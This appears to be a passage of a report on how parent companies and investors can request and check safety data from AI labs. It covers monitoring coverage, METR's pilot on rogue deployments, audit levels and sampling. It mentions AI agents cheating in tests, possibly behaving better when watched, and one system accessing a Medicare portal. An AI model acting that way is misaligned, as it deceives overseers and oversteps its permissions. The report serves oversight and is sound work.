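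The other assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), urges OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff start using a model widely. OpenAI had disclosed that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The index notes that no other company disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, so OpenAI drew criticism partly because it had disclosed more.

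The table adapts some indicators from these and earlier sources. Those marked "proposal" are suggestions, not established practice.

| Indicator | What it counts | Denominator | Data source | Likely way of gaming | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent work monitored (leading) | Sessions whose full record reaches the monitor | All agent sessions | Monitor's logs and the cloud host's bill | Leaving test or laptop sessions out of the total | Proposal |
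| Test violations caught (leading) | Planted forbidden actions that staff respond to within an hour | All planted actions | Log kept by a separate testing team | Planting easy cases or warning the staff on duty | Adapted from Stelling and colleagues |
| Evaluations finished before internal use (leading) | Models that completed all required tests before wide use by staff | All models in wide internal use | Test reports and access logs | Calling wide use a "pilot" | Adapted from Future of Life Institute |
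| Exceptions granted (leading) | Decisions to go ahead with a safety rule unmet | All decisions to which the rule applied | Approval records | Rewriting the rule so that nobody needs an exception | Proposal |
| Overdue fixes (leading) | Safety repairs past their original deadline | All open safety repairs | Repair tickets | Moving deadlines or closing tickets early | Adapted from BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel |
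| Access to model weights (leading) | People and automated accounts able to copy the files that make up a trained model | All people and accounts on the lab's systems | Access-control system | Sharing one account among many people | Proposal |
| Incident rate (lagging) | Confirmed incidents in monitored sessions | Every 100,000 monitored sessions | Incident register | Relabelling incidents as tests or glitches | Adapted from API |
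| Near misses per incident (lagging) | Forbidden actions that a safeguard stopped | Confirmed incidents | Alarm logs and staff reports | Recording trivial events to raise the ratio | Adapted from BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel |
| Time from event to detection (lagging) | Median and longest delay | All incidents found in the quarter | System logs and incident register | Dating the event from the first alarm | Proposal |
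| Time from detection to notice (lagging) | Median and longest delay before the lab tells those affected | All incidents that affected outsiders | Incident register and sent messages | Dating detection from the end of the inquiry | Adapted from state reporting deadlines |

Denominators matter as much as counts. Forty exceptions could be alarming out of 50 decisions but trivial out of 5,000. Where possible, the denominator should come from someone other than the team under review, such as the cloud host, whose bill provides it for agent sessions. For access to model weights, the number of people with access is probably more useful than their share of the workforce, because a lab that doubled its workforce could halve the share without removing anyone's access.

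### Why a count of incidents needs a coverage figure

Suppose labs A and B run the same number of agent sessions. Lab A reports 3 incidents and lab B reports 30, so lab A looks ten times safer. But lab A monitors 10 percent of its sessions, while lab B monitors 95 percent. If incidents are equally likely in unmonitored work, each lab can estimate its true total by dividing the incidents it found by the share it monitored:

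- Lab A: 3 ÷ 0.10 = 30
- Lab B: 30 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 32

By this estimate, the labs are about equally safe, but lab B knows far more about its problems. Likewise, the count of more than 80 losses of control in California's suit against OpenAI can't be fairly compared with another lab's count unless both come with a coverage figure.

The assumption behind the estimate will often be wrong. Lab A may monitor only its riskiest work, in which case the other 90 percent should contain fewer incidents than estimated. Or it may monitor only its routine work, while engineers run unusual experiments on unmonitored machines. Agents might also behave better when they can tell they are being monitored. If a lab finds *n* incidents in a monitored share *c* of its sessions, and incidents are *r* times as common in unmonitored sessions as in monitored ones, the estimated total is *n* × (1 + *r*(1 − *c*)/*c*).

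| Incidents in unmonitored work compared with monitored work | Lab A's estimated total | Lab B's estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as common | 8 | 30 |
| Equally common | 30 | 32 |
| Three times as common | 84 | 35 |

Lab A's total could be far lower or far higher than lab B's, and it's impossible to tell which from lab A's own data. Lab B's estimate barely changes because little of its work is unmonitored. Monitoring more work therefore makes the incident count more reliable, as well as catching more incidents.

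Chance adds further uncertainty. If incidents happen independently, a count of 3 is statistically compatible with a long-run average from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even if the assumption of equal risk were correct, lab A's estimate would therefore range from about 6 to 88, and lab B's from about 21 to 45. The ranges would be wider if incidents came in clusters, for example because many agents shared one flaw.

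The calculation also assumes that the monitor detects every incident in the sessions it covers. If lab A's monitor detects only half of them, the estimate doubles from 30 to 60. The coverage figure should therefore come with the share of planted violations that the lab catches.

### How long did the Medicare case take?

Measuring how long a developer takes to discover and report incidents can reveal problems that incident counts miss. On 18 June 2026, one of OpenAI's systems accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

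The total combines two delays with different causes. A long wait before detection suggests weak monitoring, while a long wait before notice suggests slow investigation or reluctance to disclose. Without the exact day of discovery, each delay has a range:

| Date of discovery | Event to detection | Detection to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 44 days | 40 days |
| 31 August | 74 days | 10 days |

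Whatever the date of discovery in August, more than half of the delay came before it, so faster detection would have helped more than faster notice. The delay between discovery and notice is harder to judge. As a rough comparison, a 10-day gap would fall within California's 15-day limit for reporting a critical safety incident and a 40-day gap would far exceed it, although the Medicare case may not meet the law's definition of such an incident. A parent company would therefore need to know the exact date and whether "discovery" meant the first alarm, the moment an employee first understood it, or the end of an inquiry.

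Searching old logs can also worsen a lab's average detection time, because the search may find incidents that happened months ago. A lab that never searches will report only the incidents it noticed quickly. It would be fairer to report incidents found by the live monitor separately from those found in later searches.

### Scores built from published evidence

Investors without access to a lab's internal figures often have to rely on public scores. For its index, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. It gathered evidence until 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese lab Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and it was the first time xAI had failed to answer since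 the index began.

Seven independent experts then graded the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators within an area as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the area scores. On its scale, an A+ is worth 4.3.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on their published safety frameworks alone. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the whole process. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Five companies appear in both assessments.

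| Company | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | 16% |

The index gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text, but the C is consistent with how it converts the other scores to letter grades. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In the SaferAI study, the median score was 18 percent and the lowest was Cohere's 8 percent. A company that copied the best provision from any framework on every criterion would score 51 percent, but only 28 percent on risk analysis, which includes indicators and thresholds. Labs have apparently done least on this part of a framework, though it would let an outsider check the rest.

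Both assessments put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. The index used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its section on safety frameworks, though its own experts did the grading. The SaferAI scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 framework, which weakened the company's pledge to pause. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent.

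Neither score is strong evidence of whether safeguards work from day to day. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a lab with strong practices and a short document could score below a lab with a well-written document that it doesn't follow. They mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. They also checked only whether a process existed, so a lab could earn credit for a danger threshold set far too high.

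The Future of Life Institute's index covers test results for released models and a record of known harms, as well as companies' promises. But the institute says it can't verify companies' claims independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The index doesn't grade spending on the security of model weights, because labs rarely disclose it. It also counts answering the institute's survey as an indicator, so a lab can raise its grade slightly by responding.

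These scores still help investors see what a lab has promised, or whether it has quietly dropped a promise since last year. If a commitment is specific, auditors can also test whether the lab is keeping it.

### What happens when an indicator becomes a target

Indicators tend to become less informative once people's pay or reputation depends on them, which economists call Goodhart's law. According to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, safety typically determined 30 percent of a BP refinery's bonus scheme, and a plant manager's target bonus was 40 percent of base pay. About 12 percent of base pay therefore depended on safety results. Because injury rates were prominent among those results, managers had good reason to reduce injuries and much less reason to fix corroded pipes, even if every figure they reported was true.

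An AI lab could meet a monitoring target by changing which sessions it counts. Suppose it monitors 80,000 of its 100,000 agent sessions and its parent company promises a bonus at 95 percent. The lab could extend the monitor to another 15,000 sessions, which might take months. With less effort, it could reclassify 16,000 unmonitored sessions as "tests" that don't count and report 80,000 out of 84,000, just over 95 percent. Reclassifying them wouldn't make anyone safer, and the people who chose to do it might sincerely believe that the old definition of which sessions count was too broad.

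Public scores can also improve without any change in safety practices. For example, a lab could raise its SaferAI score by changing "may" to "will" throughout its framework. The study warns that public assessment could encourage labs to make promises mainly for their reputation.

A parent company can make gaming harder by pairing indicators that are hard to fake at the same time. If a lab closes repair tickets before the faults are fixed, the number of overdue fixes falls, but the same faults should turn up again in the next audit. The panel saw such repeat findings at BP's refineries. Changes of definition are easier to spot if the lab has to recalculate the past year's figures under the new one. Sampling the underlying records can show whether sessions excluded as tests really were tests.

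The easiest way to lower a near-miss count is to stop reporting near misses, so it would be safer to keep these counts out of bonus calculations, or to reward staff for reports that lead to a repair. Catching test violations is a better target, provided that a separate team plants the violations and keeps changing them. A lab that trains its monitor to catch last quarter's test cases will score well on those cases but may be no better at catching anything else.

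## How is a safety data request written and answered?

Once a parent company has chosen its indicators, it has to get the figures from the lab. It would normally send a data request, a written demand for specified safety information that sets a scope and a deadline and names a respondent. Companies seldom publish the requests they send each other, so the best public view of the process comes from early 2026, when four rival labs gave confidential safety information to the same outside assessor.

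### METR's pilot with four labs

The assessor was METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. METR had already tried written questions in 2025, when it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" alongside its own tests of GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading.

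Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the 2026 pilot. METR wanted to know whether agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

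METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR sent the companies a draft of the public report one week before the planned publication date and made minor edits after their comments, but they had no right to approve the text. METR published the report on 19 May, concluding that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones.

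METR did not rely on the companies' answers alone. The table draws on METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

| Question | What the companies supplied | What METR found out for itself |
|---|---|---|
| What could internal agents do? | Accounts of how staff used agents | Results from benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks |
| Would agents attempt harmful actions? | Private reports of incidents | Cases of cheating in METR's own tests |
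| Would safeguards stop them? | Details of monitoring and model design, and statements about training | Results from four benchmarks without visible reasoning, and tests of the monitors at Anthropic |

The companies' answers seem to have mattered most on safeguards. For instance, each company stated that it had not intentionally trained its models' reasoning to look legible, a claim that an outsider would struggle to check. A METR researcher tested the monitoring from inside only at Anthropic, under a collaboration that an Anthropic employee had started separately. METR probably relied much more on self-reports about monitoring at the other three companies.

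METR says the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the release of its information. The public therefore can't tell whether more than four companies began the pilot. A parent company or investor shouldn't offer labs this option, because a lab's decision to stop answering is important safety information.

The companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves. METR noted a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting details were removed without a note. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR partly attributes these choices to its need for good working relationships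 with the labs, though it stands by its conclusions. Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is ordinary care, but the lack of comparisons is a loss for investors. METR found that the monitoring systems varied in quality, and an investor would want to know which lab had the weak ones.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October, which, judging by the dates, covered only Anthropic. METR does not appear to have published a second report on all four companies.

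This time METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could still redact material, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know how much of its reading of the evidence they have to take on trust. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

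### What a sound request contains

A request should first state which companies and dates it covers. METR assessed whole companies over a fixed period, 16 February to 16 March, and considers this much more promising than assessing a single model at its release. SpaceX, for example, would have to specify whether it was asking about xAI, Cursor or both, and whether contractors' agents counted. The period should ideally have already ended, since a lab that knows the dates in advance can watch its agents more closely during that time.

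The requester next chooses whether to ask for claims or evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that labs' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants labs and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence first. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead proposes that developers state their safety claims and outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them.

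The right approach probably depends on the question. A lab can say precisely what share of its agent sessions it monitors, once both sides have defined a session. But as Cotra points out, nobody yet has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, so on questions like that it would be more useful to ask for the incident records themselves. Even a precise figure should come with the underlying record or the database query that produced it, so that someone else can repeat the calculation.

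A blank answer could mean that nothing happened, that nobody looked or that the respondent skipped the question. METR counted "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its findings, but an absence is informative only if somebody would have noticed the event had it happened. Respondents should write "none" only if they looked, and describe the search; otherwise they should write "not known".

A named officer should then sign an attestation, a statement that the information is true and complete. There is a precedent in US law, which since 2002 has required the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify their financial reports personally. But they certify parts of the reports only to the best of their knowledge, which helps an officer who made no inquiries. A safety attestation should instead cover what the officer knows "after reasonable inquiry" and list the people and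 records consulted.

An attestation discourages lies and carelessness, but it can't reveal what nobody at the lab knows. OpenAI, for example, could not have reported the July attack on Hugging Face before learning of it.

Honest answers can turn out to be wrong, so the lab should also have a duty to correct them, and should leave the originals visible. A parent company that sees only the latest figures would not notice if a lab kept revising its monitoring coverage downwards. In a similar case in May, METR expected Anthropic to revise a report that METR had reviewed, and it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences (METR, 2026).

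The requester also needs the right to ask follow-up questions, ideally of the people who do the work. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Both sides should agree on whom to tell if an answer reveals an urgent danger. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal by the research organisation GovAI for outside assessors who work inside labs, includes this among its seven design questions.

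The requester and the lab need to agree on who may see what. A few named reviewers might read the raw logs, the requester's board might receive the figures, and the public might get a short statement. If the lab withholds something, it should describe what is missing and explain why.

Shortening a document for a wider audience can change its message. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who has read both versions of an answer should therefore confirm that they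 support the same conclusion.

### A model request on agent monitoring

Suppose a parent company writes to its subsidiary lab on 2 November 2026. Its request could be as short as this:

> This request covers the lab, its subsidiaries and any contractor running agents for them, from 1 to 31 October 2026. The head of security should reply by 20 November. An agent session is any run in which a model uses tools over several steps, including tests and work on laptops. A session counts as monitored if its full record reached the monitor within one hour. (1) How many sessions ran, and how many did you monitor? Attach daily counts and the query that produced them. (2) When was the monitor off for more than ten minutes? Give the times, the cause and the number of sessions affected. (3) How many alarms did the monitor raise, how many did a person review within 24 hours, and how many became incidents?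 Attach the alarm log. (4) What do these figures leave out, and which definitions have changed since your last reply? Answer every question. Write "none" only if you looked, and explain how. Otherwise write "not known". A named officer must sign that the answers are true and complete after reasonable inquiry, and must correct any error within five working days of finding it. We may interview the staff on duty and choose 50 sessions to inspect. Only our safety committee and two named reviewers will see the attachments.

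The lab could answer each question in very different ways:

| Question | Vague answer | Checkable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sessions | "All agent activity is monitored in line with our framework." | 40,000 sessions, of which we monitored 37,600 (94 percent). Of the other 2,400, 1,900 ran on laptops and 500 during an outage. |
| 2. Outages | "We experienced no significant disruption." | One, on 9 October from 10:00 to 16:00, after a failed software update. We compared the monitor's log with the full list of sessions and found no others. |
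| 3. Alarms | "Staff promptly review all relevant alerts." | 200 alarms. Staff reviewed 190 within 24 hours and the rest within four days. Four became incidents. |
| 4. Omissions | Left blank | One contractor's sessions: not known. We have asked for its logs. No definitions have changed. |

The person who wrote the vague answers may believe them, but words such as "significant" and "relevant" make them almost impossible to disprove. The parent company can compare the checkable answers with other records. For example, if every session outside the laptops ran on its own rented machine, the cloud host's bill should list about 38,100 machines.

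The checkable answers also make the lab look worse, because they show a six-hour outage and 2,400 unmonitored sessions. If the parent company punishes the lab's managers in response, it will probably get vague answers next month.

### Adapting the request to a minority-held lab or a rival

A parent company could send the model request almost unchanged to every subsidiary, using the same definitions and asking for separate figures. Because of *Bestfoods*, its staff should ask what happened to each alarm but leave the decisions to the lab.

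A minority investor will usually have to ask for less. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company can't publish. The total number of agent sessions could reveal something about both, especially to an investor such as Google that builds rival models. The investor could instead ask for the percentage of sessions monitored, the length of the longest outage and the number of alarms left unreviewed after a day. An outside reviewer could check the totals and logs, then tell the investor whether the percentage is right. The investor should negotiate these terms before paying for its shares, while it can still decline to invest.

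A rival lab can't demand safety data, but it can offer an exchange. Both labs could give an intermediary answers to the same questions. The intermediary would then tell each lab only whether the other monitors more than, say, 95 percent of its sessions. METR's pilot shows that rivals will share confidential information with the same outsider. However, Cotra writes that private sharing of evidence between labs has proved very difficult, and that competitors learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish. A rival might therefore have more success by proposing that every lab publish the same few figures, using the same definitions.

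### What investors have asked for

Investors' public questions about AI have been much more general than the model request. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, published expectations on responsible AI in 2023 that focus on board accountability, transparency and risk management.

Shareholders have also voted on resolutions about AI. Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, asked Microsoft in 2023, and Alphabet and Meta in 2024, to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation and how well they were managing those risks. Its proposals won about a fifth of the votes at Microsoft and about a sixth at Alphabet and at Meta, where the founders' special shares carried most of the votes. In 2024, Amazon's shareholders voted down a proposal for a board committee on AI.

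Even if Arjuna's resolutions had passed, they would probably have produced little that a safety reviewer could test. They concerned the effects of AI products on the public, and each company would have written its own report using its own definitions. Such resolutions are also usually advisory. US rules have let companies exclude proposals that try to micromanage the business, so a shareholder who asked for something more precise, such as daily counts of monitored sessions, would risk having the proposal excluded.

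Investors may ask more detailed questions in the due-diligence questionnaires they send before buying shares. Both sides normally keep these confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Amazon or Google asked Anthropic about agent monitoring before investing.

### Do detailed requests discourage labs from looking?

A lab that has to report every problem it finds may look for fewer. According to an automated summary by PulseAugur, METR's June 2025 note *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* acknowledged that disclosure could encourage developers to avoid discovering risks and could leak competitive information.

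The worry seems reasonable. A lab that builds a tool to detect outages will have outages to report, while a lab without one can truthfully write "not known". Prosecutors can also subpoena written answers years later.

One option is to limit who sees a lab's answers. The summary of METR's note mentions sharing with government bodies, external researchers or trusted intermediaries instead of the public. This would make finding a problem less embarrassing for the lab, but it would help less when the reader the lab fears most is one it must report to, such as a parent company that sets its budget.

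It may be more effective to ask what a lab did to look for problems as well as what it found. Under the model request, a lab that never looked for outages has to admit this in a response signed by an officer. A parent company can treat repeated "not known" answers as a failing in themselves, and be more lenient about problems the lab found and reported than about those someone else discovered. A minority investor has less power to do this, so the objection is harder for it to overcome.

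Requests also take up the time of the people who keep the systems safe. METR thanked staff at all four companies for their substantial effort on the pilot. If a lab had six large investors who each defined a session differently, its safety team could spend much of the month filling in forms. Investors could avoid this by agreeing on common questions, but the lab would then know exactly which figures to make look better. Changing one or two questions each quarter would make that harder without adding much work.

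## How can the answers be tested?

Suppose the lab tells its parent company that it ran 40,000 agent sessions in October, monitored 94 percent of them, and had one six-hour outage. These answers are precise and checkable, but they are still self-reported. The parent can test them in at least seven ways, some of which rely more on the lab's word than others.

### Seven methods, from most to least trusting

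Reading the lab's policies takes little effort and exposes contradictions. If the monitoring policy exempts laptops, for example, the lab can't truthfully claim to monitor everything. But policies only describe what should happen, and Homewood, Williams and colleagues warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) that a reviewer who sees only high-level documents may not notice where practice has drifted from them.

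Reconciling two records works best when different people keep them for different purposes, as with the lab's session count and the cloud host's bill. The parent should match sessions one by one, because 300 missing logs and 300 duplicates would cancel out in the totals. This method catches omissions from one record, but not activity that neither record covers, such as work on laptops, and it can't show whether the monitoring worked well. It is also weaker where the group owns the data centres, as SpaceX does, because the second record then comes from an affiliate.

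Brundage and colleagues want auditors to extend this idea to all of a lab's computing power, so that an undisclosed training run would show up as unexplained use. They concede that this is technically difficult, and that in less thorough audits, auditors will probably have to trust the lab's figures for computing power.

Sampling checks the content of records rather than their totals. A reviewer draws sessions at random and checks that each record is complete and reached the monitor on time. This catches common faults but easily misses rare ones.

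Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down. The engineer on duty during the outage might explain that the monitor often fails after updates, or that colleagues clear alarms in bulk on Friday afternoons. According to Homewood and colleagues, employees may tell a reviewer about problems they kept from senior managers. Others will stay silent because they fear retaliation, stand to gain from a launch or worry about their confidentiality agreements. The reviewer should therefore choose whom to interview, keep managers out of the room and speak to enough people that nobody can trace a remark to any one of them. An interview is only one person's account, so it helps to look for a record that confirms it.

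An outside assessor can also repeat one of the lab's evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading labs, reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that this tends to reveal mistakes in the original testing, biased scoring, and results that change when someone rewords a question slightly. The assessor needs almost the same version of the model and full notes on the procedure, which the Forum says are often hard to get. Models also vary from run to run, so the results rarely match exactly. Repeating an evaluation faithfully also repeats any flaw in its design. If a test of hacking ability really measures puzzle-solving, the new score will also be misleading.

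Testing a safeguard unannounced, for example with planted violations, shows what staff do when they don't know anyone is checking. The planted violations should be harmless and take place in an environment where nothing real is at risk. At least one of the lab's directors should approve the test and be ready to stop it, in case staff mistake it for a real attack. The method misses any kind of violation the testers didn't think of.

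Continuous access to logs requires the least trust in the lab, provided that the logs go straight to the parent or its assessor and the lab can't edit them. It catches changes between reviews, such as an engineer loosening an alarm threshold after the auditors leave. It misses events that are never logged, and it is of little use unless someone reads the logs.

The access rights described earlier largely determine who can use each method:

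| Method | Parent | Minority investor | Rival lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading policies | Yes, including internal ones | Published ones, others by contract | Published ones |
| Reconciling records | Yes, if the host reports to it directly | Through an agreed reviewer | No |
| Sampling records | Yes, with its own auditors | Through an agreed reviewer | No |
| Interviewing staff | Yes, with the lab's cooperation | Rarely, through an agreed reviewer | No |
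| Repeating an evaluation | Yes, or another lab in the group | Through an outside assessor | On released models, or by mutual agreement |
| Testing unannounced | Yes, with the lab board's approval | No, but it can ask for the results | No |
| Continuous access to logs | Yes | Only through an outside assessor | No |

Rivals have in fact tested each other. Brundage and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Anthropic assessed the safety of each other's systems.

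### How many records to sample

If a share *p* of the records is faulty, a record drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* records in a random sample are sound with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one faulty record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This formula is a close approximation when the sample is a small part of the log.

The model request let the parent choose 50 sessions to inspect. That is enough to find a common fault but not a rare one:

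| Share of records that are faulty | Chance that 50 records include a faulty one | Records needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 92 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 39 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 5 percent | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, checking about 3 ÷ *p* randomly chosen records gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation, where *p* is the share of records that contain one. The size of the log hardly matters. If 5 percent of records contain a violation, a sample of 59 works about as well for 400,000 sessions as for 40,000.

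If the parent checks a sample of 59 records and finds nothing wrong, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent of all the records are faulty. With 40,000 session records, that could still leave nearly 2,000 faulty ones. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who spots only half of them would need to check 119 records for the same confidence.

The result is void if the subsidiary picks the sample. Suppose 5 percent of the 37,600 monitored sessions have faulty records. The subsidiary could fill a sample of any practical size from the 35,720 sound ones. Even an honest employee who has to find 59 "typical" sessions will probably avoid the odd ones. The parent should ask for the full list first, draw the sample itself and collect the records quickly, before anyone has time to tidy them.

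An incomplete log causes the same problem, because a missing session cannot be selected. The monitor's log leaves out the 2,400 sessions that the monitor did not cover, so a sample from it would suggest that the lab monitors everything. The parent should first reconcile the records, then sample from the more complete list, which here would be the host's bill plus a separate list of laptop sessions.

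Random samples are also unlikely to catch a single disaster. If one agent out of 40,000 broke into another company, a sample of 299 sessions would include it less than 1 percent of the time. With only 200 alarms in the month, a reviewer could read them all and use the random sample to look for problems that raised no alarm.

The same arithmetic helps plan unannounced tests. If staff miss one in ten planted violations, 29 tests have about a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one miss.

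### How much assurance an audit gives

An investor who hears that a lab "passed an audit" needs to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on the company's statements, while those at the highest could detect a company that was trying to deceive them.

The proposed audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions, because findings about one system may not hold for the rest of the company. For example, a lab's public product may have strong controls while an internal tool with wider permissions has few. Similarly, a parent company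 would be wrong to audit Cursor and assume the result also held for xAI.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access | Can detect | Can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, tested from outside; some internal documents; key staff | Glaring gaps; dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
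| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of logs; decision records; staff from several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, relevant staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
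| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As above, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody foresaw |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates. For the lab's claim about agent monitoring, the important step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2, because an AAL-1 auditor would largely accept the 94 percent figure, while an AAL-2 auditor would sample the logs and ask staff how they handle alarms.

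Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice as of December 2025. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. Most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users, and they focused much more on the models than on the organisations developing them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They predicted that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in early and late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

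Access has widened since then. METR's pilot looked at four whole companies, and by October 2026 Anthropic had given METR employee-level access, according to NDTV. That is probably closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, but the level also depends on how much of the company's account the assessor checks.

### Reviewing a lab against its own framework

Auditors need a standard to judge a lab against, and the most readily available one is the lab's own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues propose that labs hire an independent party to review whether they follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to such reviews in 2025. A compliance review doesn't assess whether the framework is good enough, so a lab with a weak framework could pass easily.

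Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of reviewer. They rate the Big Four accounting firms highly for risk management, experience of compliance reviews, reputation and handling of secrets, but say these firms know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR know the technology well but had no experience of compliance reviews. The obvious solution is to pair an accounting firm with an evaluation firm, though it may then be unclear which was responsible if something goes wrong.

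The reviewer then needs something specific to check. Frameworks contain many promises, such as keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating each promise into controls, which are concrete measures that either exist or don't. For the safety case, these might include two named people who oversee it and a quarterly review of possible threats. The reviewer tests a random set of controls and reports the exceptions. However, the lab or a firm it hires would write the controls, so a parent company should check that they aren't too easy to meet before relying on the result.

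The proposal offers three packages, and labs can mix them:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and several specialists |
| Evidence | High-level documents, such as board minutes | Also records of procedures, and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
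| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the lab falls short | No delay to its plans | Some delays until it complies in a few key areas | Some delays until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the lab chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The minimalist review would be almost useless to an investor, because the reviewer wouldn't examine any logs and the public might learn only that the review had happened. In the two stronger versions, customers, industry bodies and government agencies would privately receive more information than the public. Homewood and colleagues mention investors only in a footnote, as others a lab might consider including, so a minority investor would again need a contractual right to the detailed report.

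Staff may behave better when they know an annual review is coming. A few unannounced tests between reviews would help show whether good behaviour lasts.

### What internal audit adds

A parent company can do some checks with its own staff. Schuett (2023) reports in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that most listed companies divide risk management according to the Three Lines Model. The first line is the unit that does the work, here the engineers who run the agents and the monitor. The second is the risk function, which supports and challenges the engineers. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in operations, tests whether the first two lines are doing their jobs, and reports directly to the board.

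After the six-hour outage, the engineers would repair the monitor, and the risk function would record the outage and ask why it lasted so long. Internal audit would check whether the risk function's list of outages was complete. Schuett explains that the chief risk officer reports to the board on how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit advises the board on how far to trust that report.

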